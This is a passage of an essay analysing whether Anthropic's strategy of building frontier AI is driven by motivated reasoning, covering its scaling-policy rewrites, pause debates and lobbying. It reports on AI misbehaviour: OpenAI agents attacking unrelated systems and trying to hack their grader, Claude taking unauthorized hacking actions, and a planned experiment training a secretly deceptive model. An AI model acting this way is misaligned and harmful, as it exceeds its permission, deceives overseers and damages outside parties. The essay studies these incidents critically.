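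These proposals also suit Anthropic. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". An agreement that slows everyone equally keeps the leading companies ahead. It may also be the only kind the other leading companies would sign, so its convenience for Anthropic doesn't make it a bad idea. But supporting it isn't strong evidence that Anthropic is doing everything in its power.

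### Does safety research need frontier models?

In 2023 Vox described an experiment that Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic was planning. The team wanted a version of Claude with a public goal, such as being helpful, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers would then apply a standard method that uses human ratings to train a model's behavior, and see whether the deception survived. Kaplan warned Hubinger not to assume that it would. Ordinary training might remove simple deception, and they could find out only by building a deceptive model.

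Some safety problems can't be studied in weaker models. In September Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently enough to do this, so nobody could have studied the behavior in them.

However, researchers can use a frontier model without working for a company that builds one. Governments could require companies to admit outside researchers, and Amodei already wants every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic could reply that such access is still rare, and that outsiders generally can't change how a company trains its models. That is a good reason for some safety researchers to work inside frontier labs, but a weaker reason to found another lab, since the researchers could have joined existing ones.

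Amodei says he opposed a pause in 2023 because using it to address the alignment risks of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Yet Anthropic was building such models at the time partly because, as Kaplan said, its safety research needed them. Both men could be right if some research needed the models of the day and the most important research had to wait for better ones. But a lab can say about every model that some safety research needs it and that the most important research must wait for the next one.

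By September 2026 Amodei was calling current models "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers have years of work to do on existing models, and their need for a frontier model is a weaker reason to build the next one than it was in 2023. His call to slow down is consistent with this conclusion.

Alexander answers this too, arguing that researchers may learn most from AI systems on the brink of superintelligence, which could also do much of the work. He therefore wants companies to use up their lead as late as possible. This is a serious point, but it only supports a lab being ahead at one particular moment, and nobody can say in advance when that will be.

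Vox noted in 2023 that someone could call it "more than a little self-serving" for Anthropic to say that it needed billions of dollars to do effective safety research. Investors valued the company at $4.1 billion at the time, and by the end of its first day on the stock market it was worth about 400 times as much. Anthropic's leaders answered Vox by describing legal arrangements meant to stop profit from overriding the mission. Those arrangements address the worry about greed, but they don't show that the research needed the money. Outside researchers could test whether it did by trying to reproduce the most useful safety results of the past five years on models well behind the frontier at the time of each result.

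### Getting rivals to copy good behavior

The most concrete account of the race to the top is Amodei's description of hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many joined because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they rejected that the practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always start to take a much greater interest in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and that people underestimate these effects because they are often implicit and decentralized.

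The mechanism makes sense, since companies compete hard for good researchers. But Amodei doesn't say what X was, which company changed, or whether its interest led to anything. He also has the most to gain from the story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may cite X to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic. Rivals would then misjudge how much recruits care about it. Their mistake could still spread good practices, at least until they noticed it.

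Better evidence comes from written safety policies. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the conditions under which it would release frontier models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote their own frameworks, and California and New York adopted the idea in state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts this as an important success, though he sharply criticizes Anthropic for breaking its commitments. CA23 also thinks that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. These concessions are stronger evidence than Anthropic's own account because critics of the strategy have no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits.

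The policies also partly answer an early criticism. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, that the company hadn't discussed whether other labs would take any notice of its safety work. At least some of them evidently did. How much they would have done anyway remains uncertain. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing failures and lawsuits, and a rival might have written a similar framework a year later for those reasons alone. The people who wrote OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks would know best, and a researcher could interview them.

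Mowshowitz's main objection is that when Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, it induces rivals to run both races. This would be worthwhile if Anthropic's standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he thinks they are "still woefully inadequate". Rivals can also follow Anthropic when it weakens its commitments. Its decision to drop its promise to pause made it easier for every other company to ask why it should promise anything.

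Influence over law can also be good or bad. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. It would have overridden much state AI law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the company would revise the wording. He added that some members of Congress won't back a bill unless it restrains some regulation. Mowshowitz responded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft did not set a very strong standard.

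Anthropic has also done some helpful work on legislation. Amodei says the company played a key role in California's law when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. There is therefore quite good evidence that Anthropic can influence law. It is harder to say whether its influence makes the law stricter than it would otherwise be, and the people who negotiated these bills could help answer that.

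### Staying more careful than rivals

CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but considers it obvious that Anthropic's models are less "prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning they misbehave less often in ordinary ways. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But the premise is about the future, when the company will have far more to lose.

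Matuschak's notes make the strongest objection, which is that the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". He found no discussion of these incentives in the 2023 statement, and thought that if Anthropic claimed it would resist them, it needed to explain at length how. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. The stakes have since grown, as nearly all of the company's employees became millionaires after its stock listing, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

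Anthropic's history gives another reason for doubt. OpenAI's founders also meant to build AGI more responsibly than others would. By 2021, several of its senior staff had decided that it was no longer safe enough and left to found Anthropic. If they were right, the best-known earlier attempt to stay careful at the frontier had failed within six years. Anthropic's founders could reply that they learned from this and designed their company differently. They may have, but most founders think they have learned from the last company's mistakes, so their belief is weak evidence that they did.

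A lab can also satisfy this premise while becoming less careful every year, as long as its rivals stay worse. Being the most careful matters most if making AI safe is hard but possible. Careless companies will also manage it if it is easy, and even careful ones will fail if it is hard enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that otherwise things look grim for everyone. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He needs to believe something like this for the strategy to make sense, so it is one of the beliefs he should test hardest.

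A former employee quoted in The Week says that many people at Anthropic think they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and therefore consider it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. The premise that a lab will stay careful is useful to the lab because staff who are sure of it see anything that makes the company bigger as a safety measure.

Outsiders can test how a released model behaves but not how its maker decides what to do next. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Evaluators inside Anthropic could have seen it, but they would also need access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind to say which lab was the most careful.

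### The cost of going faster

Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy has a drawback. The race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports the strategy overall.

In a footnote he adds that a company behind the leader can also run a race to the top, though not "quite as powerfully". This concession is important because it means Anthropic could keep much of its influence while doing less to speed up its rivals. In response, Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic doesn't settle for second place, or joint first.

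Anthropic may once have planned to stay just behind the frontier. It held Claude back at first, and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research was relevant, but not at the front, to avoid worsening the race. This account is secondhand, and one employee's remark isn't a policy. By November 2026, though, Anthropic was releasing some of the most capable models in the world. That fall, one of the complaints made by a critic, Nathan Calvin, was about a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

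In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. This is consistent with his footnote, since a company can be at the frontier without leading. Together, the two remarks are a case for staying close behind the leader.

Being first matters more if the plan is to use up a lead. Alexander discusses leads of two and six months, while CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than one month. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a few weeks would seem to reduce it very little. Anthropic's defenders could say that AI systems will by then do alignment research very fast, or that several careful companies could pause together and have a longer joint lead. Both are possible, but a joint pause depends on companies trusting one another when they would gain the most from cheating.

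Amodei's view of 2023 suggests a better defense of Anthropic's early years. If the models of that time were too weak to learn much from, reaching better ones sooner didn't use up much valuable research time. On this view, the important period runs from the first models worth studying to the first ones that could cause a catastrophe, and acceleration in 2023 need not have shortened it. But faster progress then gave governments and the public less time to prepare. The defense also doesn't apply to 2026, because by Amodei's own account models are now well worth studying and progress is too fast.

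Hardly anyone can check how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. The rivals might have memos showing that they brought a launch forward or bought more computers because of a new version of Claude, but they have little reason to publish them, and Anthropic has little reason to ask for them.

### How a small bias could reverse the answer

The frontier argument weighs a lab's benefits against its harms, so a modest bias in estimating each can make a harmful plan look helpful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an existential catastrophe would be 20 percent without a certain lab. The lab's research and influence cut the risk by 3 percentage points, but its acceleration of AI development adds 4, so the lab raises the risk to 21 percent.

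The people who run the lab overestimate the benefit by 20 percent, at 3.6 points, and underestimate the harm by 20 percent, at 3.2 points. They see a net benefit of 0.4 points and conclude that the lab lowers the risk to 19.6 percent. A colleague who checked either estimate alone would probably let it pass.

More generally, let B be the true benefit, C the true cost, and b the size of the bias, which is the same in both estimates. The lab sees a net benefit of

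B(1 + b) − C(1 − b),

which is above zero when b is greater than (C − B) ÷ (C + B). With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 4, that is 1 ÷ 7, so any bias above about 14 percent reverses the answer. If the cost were 8 points, the bias would have to exceed 5 ÷ 11, or about 45 percent. Bias matters most when the truth is close.

The example doesn't show that Anthropic does more harm than good. If the true benefit were 4 points and the true cost 3, the lab would be right to exist, and the same bias would only make it overestimate its net benefit. Critics who underrated the benefit by 20 percent and overrated the cost by 20 percent would then see a net harm of 0.4 points and wrongly want to close the lab. Nobody has measured whether anyone at an AI company has a bias of 20 percent, and honest mistakes could produce the same two errors.

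### What else could the lab do?

Amodei compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it, but a company that raised $81 billion in November has options besides continuing as it is or disappearing. It could stay a little behind the frontier, study models without building more capable ones, or stop and campaign for everyone else to stop. The frontier argument therefore requires showing that building frontier models is better than the best of these options, which is harder than showing that it is better than having no Anthropic.

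Alexander's *Against SURA* argues mainly against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do and that their employees should quit. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but thinks a careful company that stops alone gives up the backup plan for very little gain. Amodei is less keen on any pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

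Anthropic's position in June 2026 was between these. Futurism reported that the company wrote it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. But the company also warned that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up". Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, an opinion column, quotes that line and calls the company's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, says that many people took the call for a pause as lip service, but that the reason for not pausing alone sounds plausible.

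In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz argues that someone who is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. He also thinks that people who quit the major labs and raise the alarm obviously achieve something. Both he and Alexander support campaigning for a global pause, so they disagree mostly about what careful companies should do while there isn't one.

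Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the backup plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares it with the openly domineering view of an American tech entrepreneur who wants to get ahead of everyone else. Alexander's version sounds far wiser, but Buterin thinks the two amount to the same plan: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. The comparison doesn't show that the plan is wrong, since some group could really be more careful than the others. But nearly every group believes this about itself, and each one that acts on the belief speeds up the race for the rest.

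*Pause from behind*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, uses a simple model to show when pausing could be the better choice. Two developers are racing to superintelligence. Each can keep racing or pause, and a pause lowers the risk of an AI takeover by some number of percentage points. The first to finish either gains complete control of the world or loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. Under certain conditions, the developer that is behind does best to pause and prove to the leader that it has paused. It was unlikely to win anyway, and a leader with no close rival can take more care.

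Anthropic was behind when it started in 2021, so the model is a better guide to whether it should have entered the race than to what it should do now. The model also includes only two developers. If a reckless third developer were close to the front, the leader couldn't relax much if Anthropic dropped out, which is roughly what Anthropic says about its rivals.

CA23's first argument for the strategy is that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and that Anthropic's plan is one of very few that anyone has fully laid out. That detail is a real advantage over vague alternatives, but it may also reflect which groups got funding, since a small campaign group can't afford to work out a plan so fully.

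The choice between continuing and pausing may depend on how likely it is that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 LessWrong post, recounts a conversation in which its writer and Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that a 15 percent chance would be enough to matter to their disagreement about strategy. But Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5 percent, and the writer admits that the right strategy would be much less clear at that level.

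The writer guesses that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for treating this risk as low, but says proving them wrong has been harder than expected. Nobody has the data to show whether 5 or 15 percent is closer to the truth, so either side could end up favoring the number that suits it. Anthropic could ask alignment researchers who have never worked at a frontier lab or campaigned against one to estimate the same risk, without telling them its own estimate.

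## Signs of motivated reasoning, tested on Anthropic's record

Outsiders can't see how fairly Anthropic's leaders weighed the frontier argument, but they can see what the company wrote and did afterward. A sign of motivated reasoning is a pattern that is more likely if the reasoning is biased than if it isn't. No single sign proves bias, because honest people also change their reasons, rewrite their promises and hesitate to make sacrifices.

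Suppose 60 of every 100 biased organizations rewrite a promise when keeping it would soon hurt their interests, and 40 of every 100 unbiased ones do the same. A critic who starts out thinking an organization is equally likely to be biased or unbiased should raise her estimate that it is biased from 50 to 60 percent when she sees this happen. If she saw five independent signs of that strength, her estimate would reach about 88 percent. If she saw three and the other two were absent, it would be back at 60 percent, so she has to count the missing signs as well as those she finds. One decision can also produce several signs, which makes a full set weaker evidence of bias than this calculation suggests.

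### The conclusion stays while the reasons change

People who hold a view for a particular reason should become less sure of it when the reason goes away. If they are just as sure as before and have found a new reason, the old one may never have mattered much. But people also learn better reasons for views they already hold. Doctors still recommend exercise, for example, although research has replaced some of their original reasons.

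Anthropic concludes that it should build frontier models. In its early years, some people heard a reassuring argument for this, that the company would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward. The evidence that anyone at Anthropic promised this is secondhand. The LessWrong commenter remembered an employee saying something similar, and Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, as saying that employees told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less. Mowshowitz had the same impression and says people made major life decisions because of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, admits that the evidence for such promises is largely private. The philosopher Robert Long suggests that Anthropic's official position never strictly implied a promise, but that the company gave people the impression of one and benefited from it.

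By 2026 Amodei was arguing that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead. In his October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the advantage of being at the frontier "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". Under the old argument, Anthropic looked harmless because it was behind. Under the new one it looks useful because it is ahead, but both arguments support building the next model.

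Amodei doesn't accept that the reasons have changed, and wrote in November that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same today". He may be right that its core is still influence on rivals, even if the company now prefers a different position in the race. A company whose rivals ignored it while it was behind would also have a good reason to want to lead.

However, he doesn't name the occasions that taught him this lesson, and the best-documented case is evidence against it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when most people thought OpenAI had the best model. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This is probably Anthropic's clearest success in changing its rivals' behavior, and it came when the company was near the frontier but not leading.

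Bloom says the case for trusting Anthropic changed again after the idea of not pushing the frontier lapsed. It then rested on the Responsible Scaling Policy, until the company weakened that too. The case now relies more on Anthropic publishing what it knows about the risks. People defending a fixed conclusion are more likely to replace their reasons like this. But the sign seems to be only weakly present, because everyone in AI has had to revise a great deal since 2022 and the earliest reason in the series comes from private conversations.

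### A commitment changes when it is about to bind

A promise to hold back doesn't restrict an organization until it applies. If an organization rewrites its promises mainly when they are about to apply, and always in ways that let it carry on, its interests have probably influenced what it finds reasonable. But that is also when people discover whether a promise was sensible. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy about models that nobody had built, so it was bound to get some things wrong.

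In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's central promise was "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards. It expected its commitments to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

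Anthropic had already considered that it might use its rivals as an excuse. It explained in a footnote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would measure the risk from its models against a world without other companies' advanced AI. If those companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Later versions gave rivals a much larger role. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how the exceptions grew.

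| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How rivals' behavior could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
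| 3.0, February 2026 | When it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures | In other situations, it makes no promise to delay |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists strong safeguards that the company thinks the whole industry should adopt, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic warns that careful developers might pause while careless ones race ahead, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

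Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and more powerful models exist before such studies finish. The second was that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The third was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The research institute RAND calls its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

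Anthropic also considered defining the later levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favor, because loose definitions would have preserved its well-known promise and been much harder for outsiders to notice.

Competition is a less convincing reason for changing course. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic had strong competitors in 2023 too, and its footnote shows that it was thinking about them. By its own account, it had hoped that the dangers would be clear to the world by the time models became this capable, and that governments would help. So Anthropic seems to have made a unilateral promise partly because it didn't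 expect to have to act alone.

The timing also looks bad. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one in version 3.0, and Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to making the case. It did publish a report on the closely related risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

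In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It disclosed the lapse itself and said it made the change because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In another example, from May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer had to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders, and it began applying that level to its models the same month. It said that few employees could steal a model and that other routes to misuse were more likely.

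The best defense of the rewrite comes from Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced very expensive safeguards, or even a pause, if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold. This gave it an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't. If so, the pause commitment was a cause of motivated reasoning, and dropping it removed that incentive. Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

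Anthropic had gained a good deal from its promise to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger rebuking someone who had complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering toward the Sirens.

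Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. The 2023 policy included a procedure for the board to amend it, so Anthropic was following its own rules. But people trusted the company partly because of a promise that it withdrew before the promise had led to a pause.

Anthropic has mostly loosened its duties to stop and added duties to disclose. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy requires a report on risks every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. A revision in April 2026 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, to request outside reviews of those reports. By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and they consider the new reports valuable. But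 publishing a report burdens a company far less than stopping does, and an unbiased company would presumably have tightened its duty to stop at least once. This sign is clearly present and is the strongest evidence of bias in Anthropic's record.

### No stated result would change the plan

Organizations often say they would change course if they turned out to be wrong. If they never say what evidence would show they were wrong, they can explain away bad news one piece at a time. Sometimes they have a good reason not to specify it. A surgeon can't list every finding that would make her abandon an operation, but she may still be willing to stop.

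In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no experiment, level of risk or date to this promise. It depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and a self-serving bias would distort those beliefs. Clifford's shipowner could have made the same promise and still sent his ship to sea, because he had persuaded himself that it was safe.

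The 2023 policy came much closer to a real test, because it named dangerous abilities and the safeguards each required. Anthropic's best excuse for not attaching a new test to Amodei's promise is the trouble it had with those thresholds. But a company can decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It could make a similar rule about stopping, such as a promise to train nothing more capable after a certain date unless a panel of outside experts agreed that Anthropic could detect a model hiding its goals.

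Version 3.0 includes conditions for delay, but they depend on competitors as well as danger. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a careless competitor is close behind, the policy doesn't require a delay however dangerous the model is. These conditions follow from the frontier argument, so they can't reveal that the argument is wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but the clarification doesn't give it a reason to pause.

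Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says he has a document describing when he would consider a unilateral pause a good idea. Someone trying to guard against bias would write such a document, but it would be much more useful if Karnofsky published it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will almost always find an excuse to go ahead, and he has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

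The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it has published an assessment of its own theory of change, including the failures. In February 2026, it wrote that its thresholds had not created much agreement about the risks and that governments had moved slowly. Few companies admit such things about their strategies. But these failures also weaken a premise of the frontier argument, that a company at the frontier can influence governments. Anthropic responded by requiring less of itself, and didn't discuss whether having less influence than it had hoped made building the models harder to justify. It has let results change its methods, but it has not stated a result that would change its decision to be at the frontier.

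### Unequal scrutiny

A person applies unequal scrutiny if she demands stronger evidence for an unwelcome option than for a welcome one. Different standards are fair, though, if the options carry different risks or if circumstances have changed.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. By 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that since roughly that summer, AI had been helping to build better AI, which had made progress drastically faster. The second was an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Someone with no stake in AI could easily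 have changed their mind for the same reasons.

But Anthropic did have an answer to his question in 2023. It wrote in its policy that September that it would use a pause to add the security and other measures needed for safe training, while its partners kept access to existing models. When it delayed a training run in 2026, it planned to use the time for much the same things. Amodei could fairly reply that the policy was about a pause once models had become dangerous, while campaigners in 2023 wanted one immediately. That answers part of the objection, although better security would have been useful in 2023 too.

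Amodei also seems to treat obstacles as reasons to reject a pause, but as problems to solve in his own plan for a coordinated slowdown. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. But he admits that parts of his plan are legally difficult, and that an agreement with authoritarian governments would be hard to verify. A pause faces the same obstacles.

This also has a reasonable defense. Slowing down requires less of everyone than a pause does, so a country that keeps its word loses less if another one cheats. Some of the steps are also useful without the others. But a pause could also begin with a few companies or countries, and Amodei doesn't explain how much harder he thinks a pause would be.

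Self-interest would also have led Anthropic to change its mind about slowing AI development. In 2023 it was a small company trying to catch up, and a pause would have kept it in a weak position, whereas a general slowdown in 2026 would preserve a strong one. Since the evidence and the company's interests changed in the same direction, Amodei's change of mind is weak evidence of which one persuaded him.

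Anthropic's explanation of its own failures is a better test. The company wrote in a letter to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had bad goals. Yet Amodei treated the OpenAI incident as a serious warning about alignment. Blaming circumstances for one's own failures but not for other people's is self-serving bias in the narrow sense psychologists use.

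However, at least one case does seem to have involved a misconfiguration, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. The letter looks biased, but Anthropic corrected it, so this sign is weak at best.

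### Safety steps only when they are cheap

If an organization takes safety steps only when they require little sacrifice, self-interest is probably limiting what it does. A list of such steps doesn't show much, because any sensible organization takes them first. Steps that lose the organization money or a competitive advantage are more useful evidence. Anthropic does better on this sign than on any other.

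Much of the evidence comes from an argument on X in October 2026. On October 19, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic's response to criticism of a bill it had drafted still didn't address the main issue. He also listed nine of the company's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its image as a careful company. Amodei replied at length two days later, and Mowshowitz summarizes both sides.

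| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks; huge internal spending on speeding up AI research | This is ordinary business, and it began before he called for slowing down |
| Dropping the unilateral pause commitment; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
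| The letter to Congress; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

The answer about ordinary business is the weakest. Calvin was asking whether Anthropic's ordinary business is consistent with its warnings, and Anthropic is spending heavily to speed up AI research, which Amodei now considers dangerous. The spending began before he called for slowing down, but that is little defense unless he plans to reduce it.

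Amodei also listed nine choices that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. The most impressive concerns Mythos, a very capable class of models that Anthropic first had in February 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did not make these models generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Four months is a long time to hold back a product in such a fast-moving industry. By October, Anthropic itself was saying that a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

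A purely commercial company might also have waited, since a major cyberattack using Mythos would have been terrible for business, especially shortly before a stock listing. But it would have been tempted to release the models with weaker safeguards and hope nothing went wrong. A company that cares about safety is much more likely to have delayed the release than one that only talks about it.

Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. This loses it revenue, although nobody outside the company knows how much, and may win it some political support in Washington. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that, according to Amodei, biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point for their own models. This loss of business is easier for outsiders to check, because they can ask biologists which models they have stopped using.

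The cost of the other choices is harder to estimate. Amodei's examples include supporting California's AI safety law, clashing with the US Department of War, backing limits on chip exports, publishing detailed reports on Anthropic's models, giving 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund, and publishing an essay on AI policy. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on the list came at substantial cost. He doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thinks legitimate outside pressures forced Anthropic into several of them.

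Both men chose examples that supported their own view, so comparing the lengths of their lists is pointless. A fair count would start from every decision in which safety and profit conflicted, including those that never became public. But a single genuine, expensive safety step would disprove the claim that Anthropic takes such steps only when they are cheap, and the Mythos delay very probably was one.

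### The leaked bill

A company risks little by publicly supporting regulation, because most proposals never become law. Its private requests are a better guide to the burdens it will accept. Politico revealed Anthropic's draft federal bill on October 16, 2026, and the full 37-page text appeared three days later.

Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt to a dangerous model, according to Tech Trenches. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics thought this would cancel parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, an endorsement Amodei listed among the company's costly choices.

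Six weeks later, Amodei was publicly asking for much more. He wanted officials to be able to block a model's training or release if its safeguards didn't match its abilities. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wanted states to be free to go further than federal law, and AI companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they complied with that law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. He had found the leaked draft stronger than an existing bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing.

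The difference between the draft and the essay could mean that Anthropic wants less regulation than it claims in public, that the draft was an opening offer to reluctant politicians, or that the company listened to its critics. The last explanation would count against bias, since people defending their interests don't usually give way within six weeks. But the essay doesn't commit Anthropic to much yet. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei names no bill text, sponsor or committee for his proposed speed limit. If the company lobbies for the stronger rules once Congress starts negotiating over them, that will be better evidence than either document.

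### Slower training

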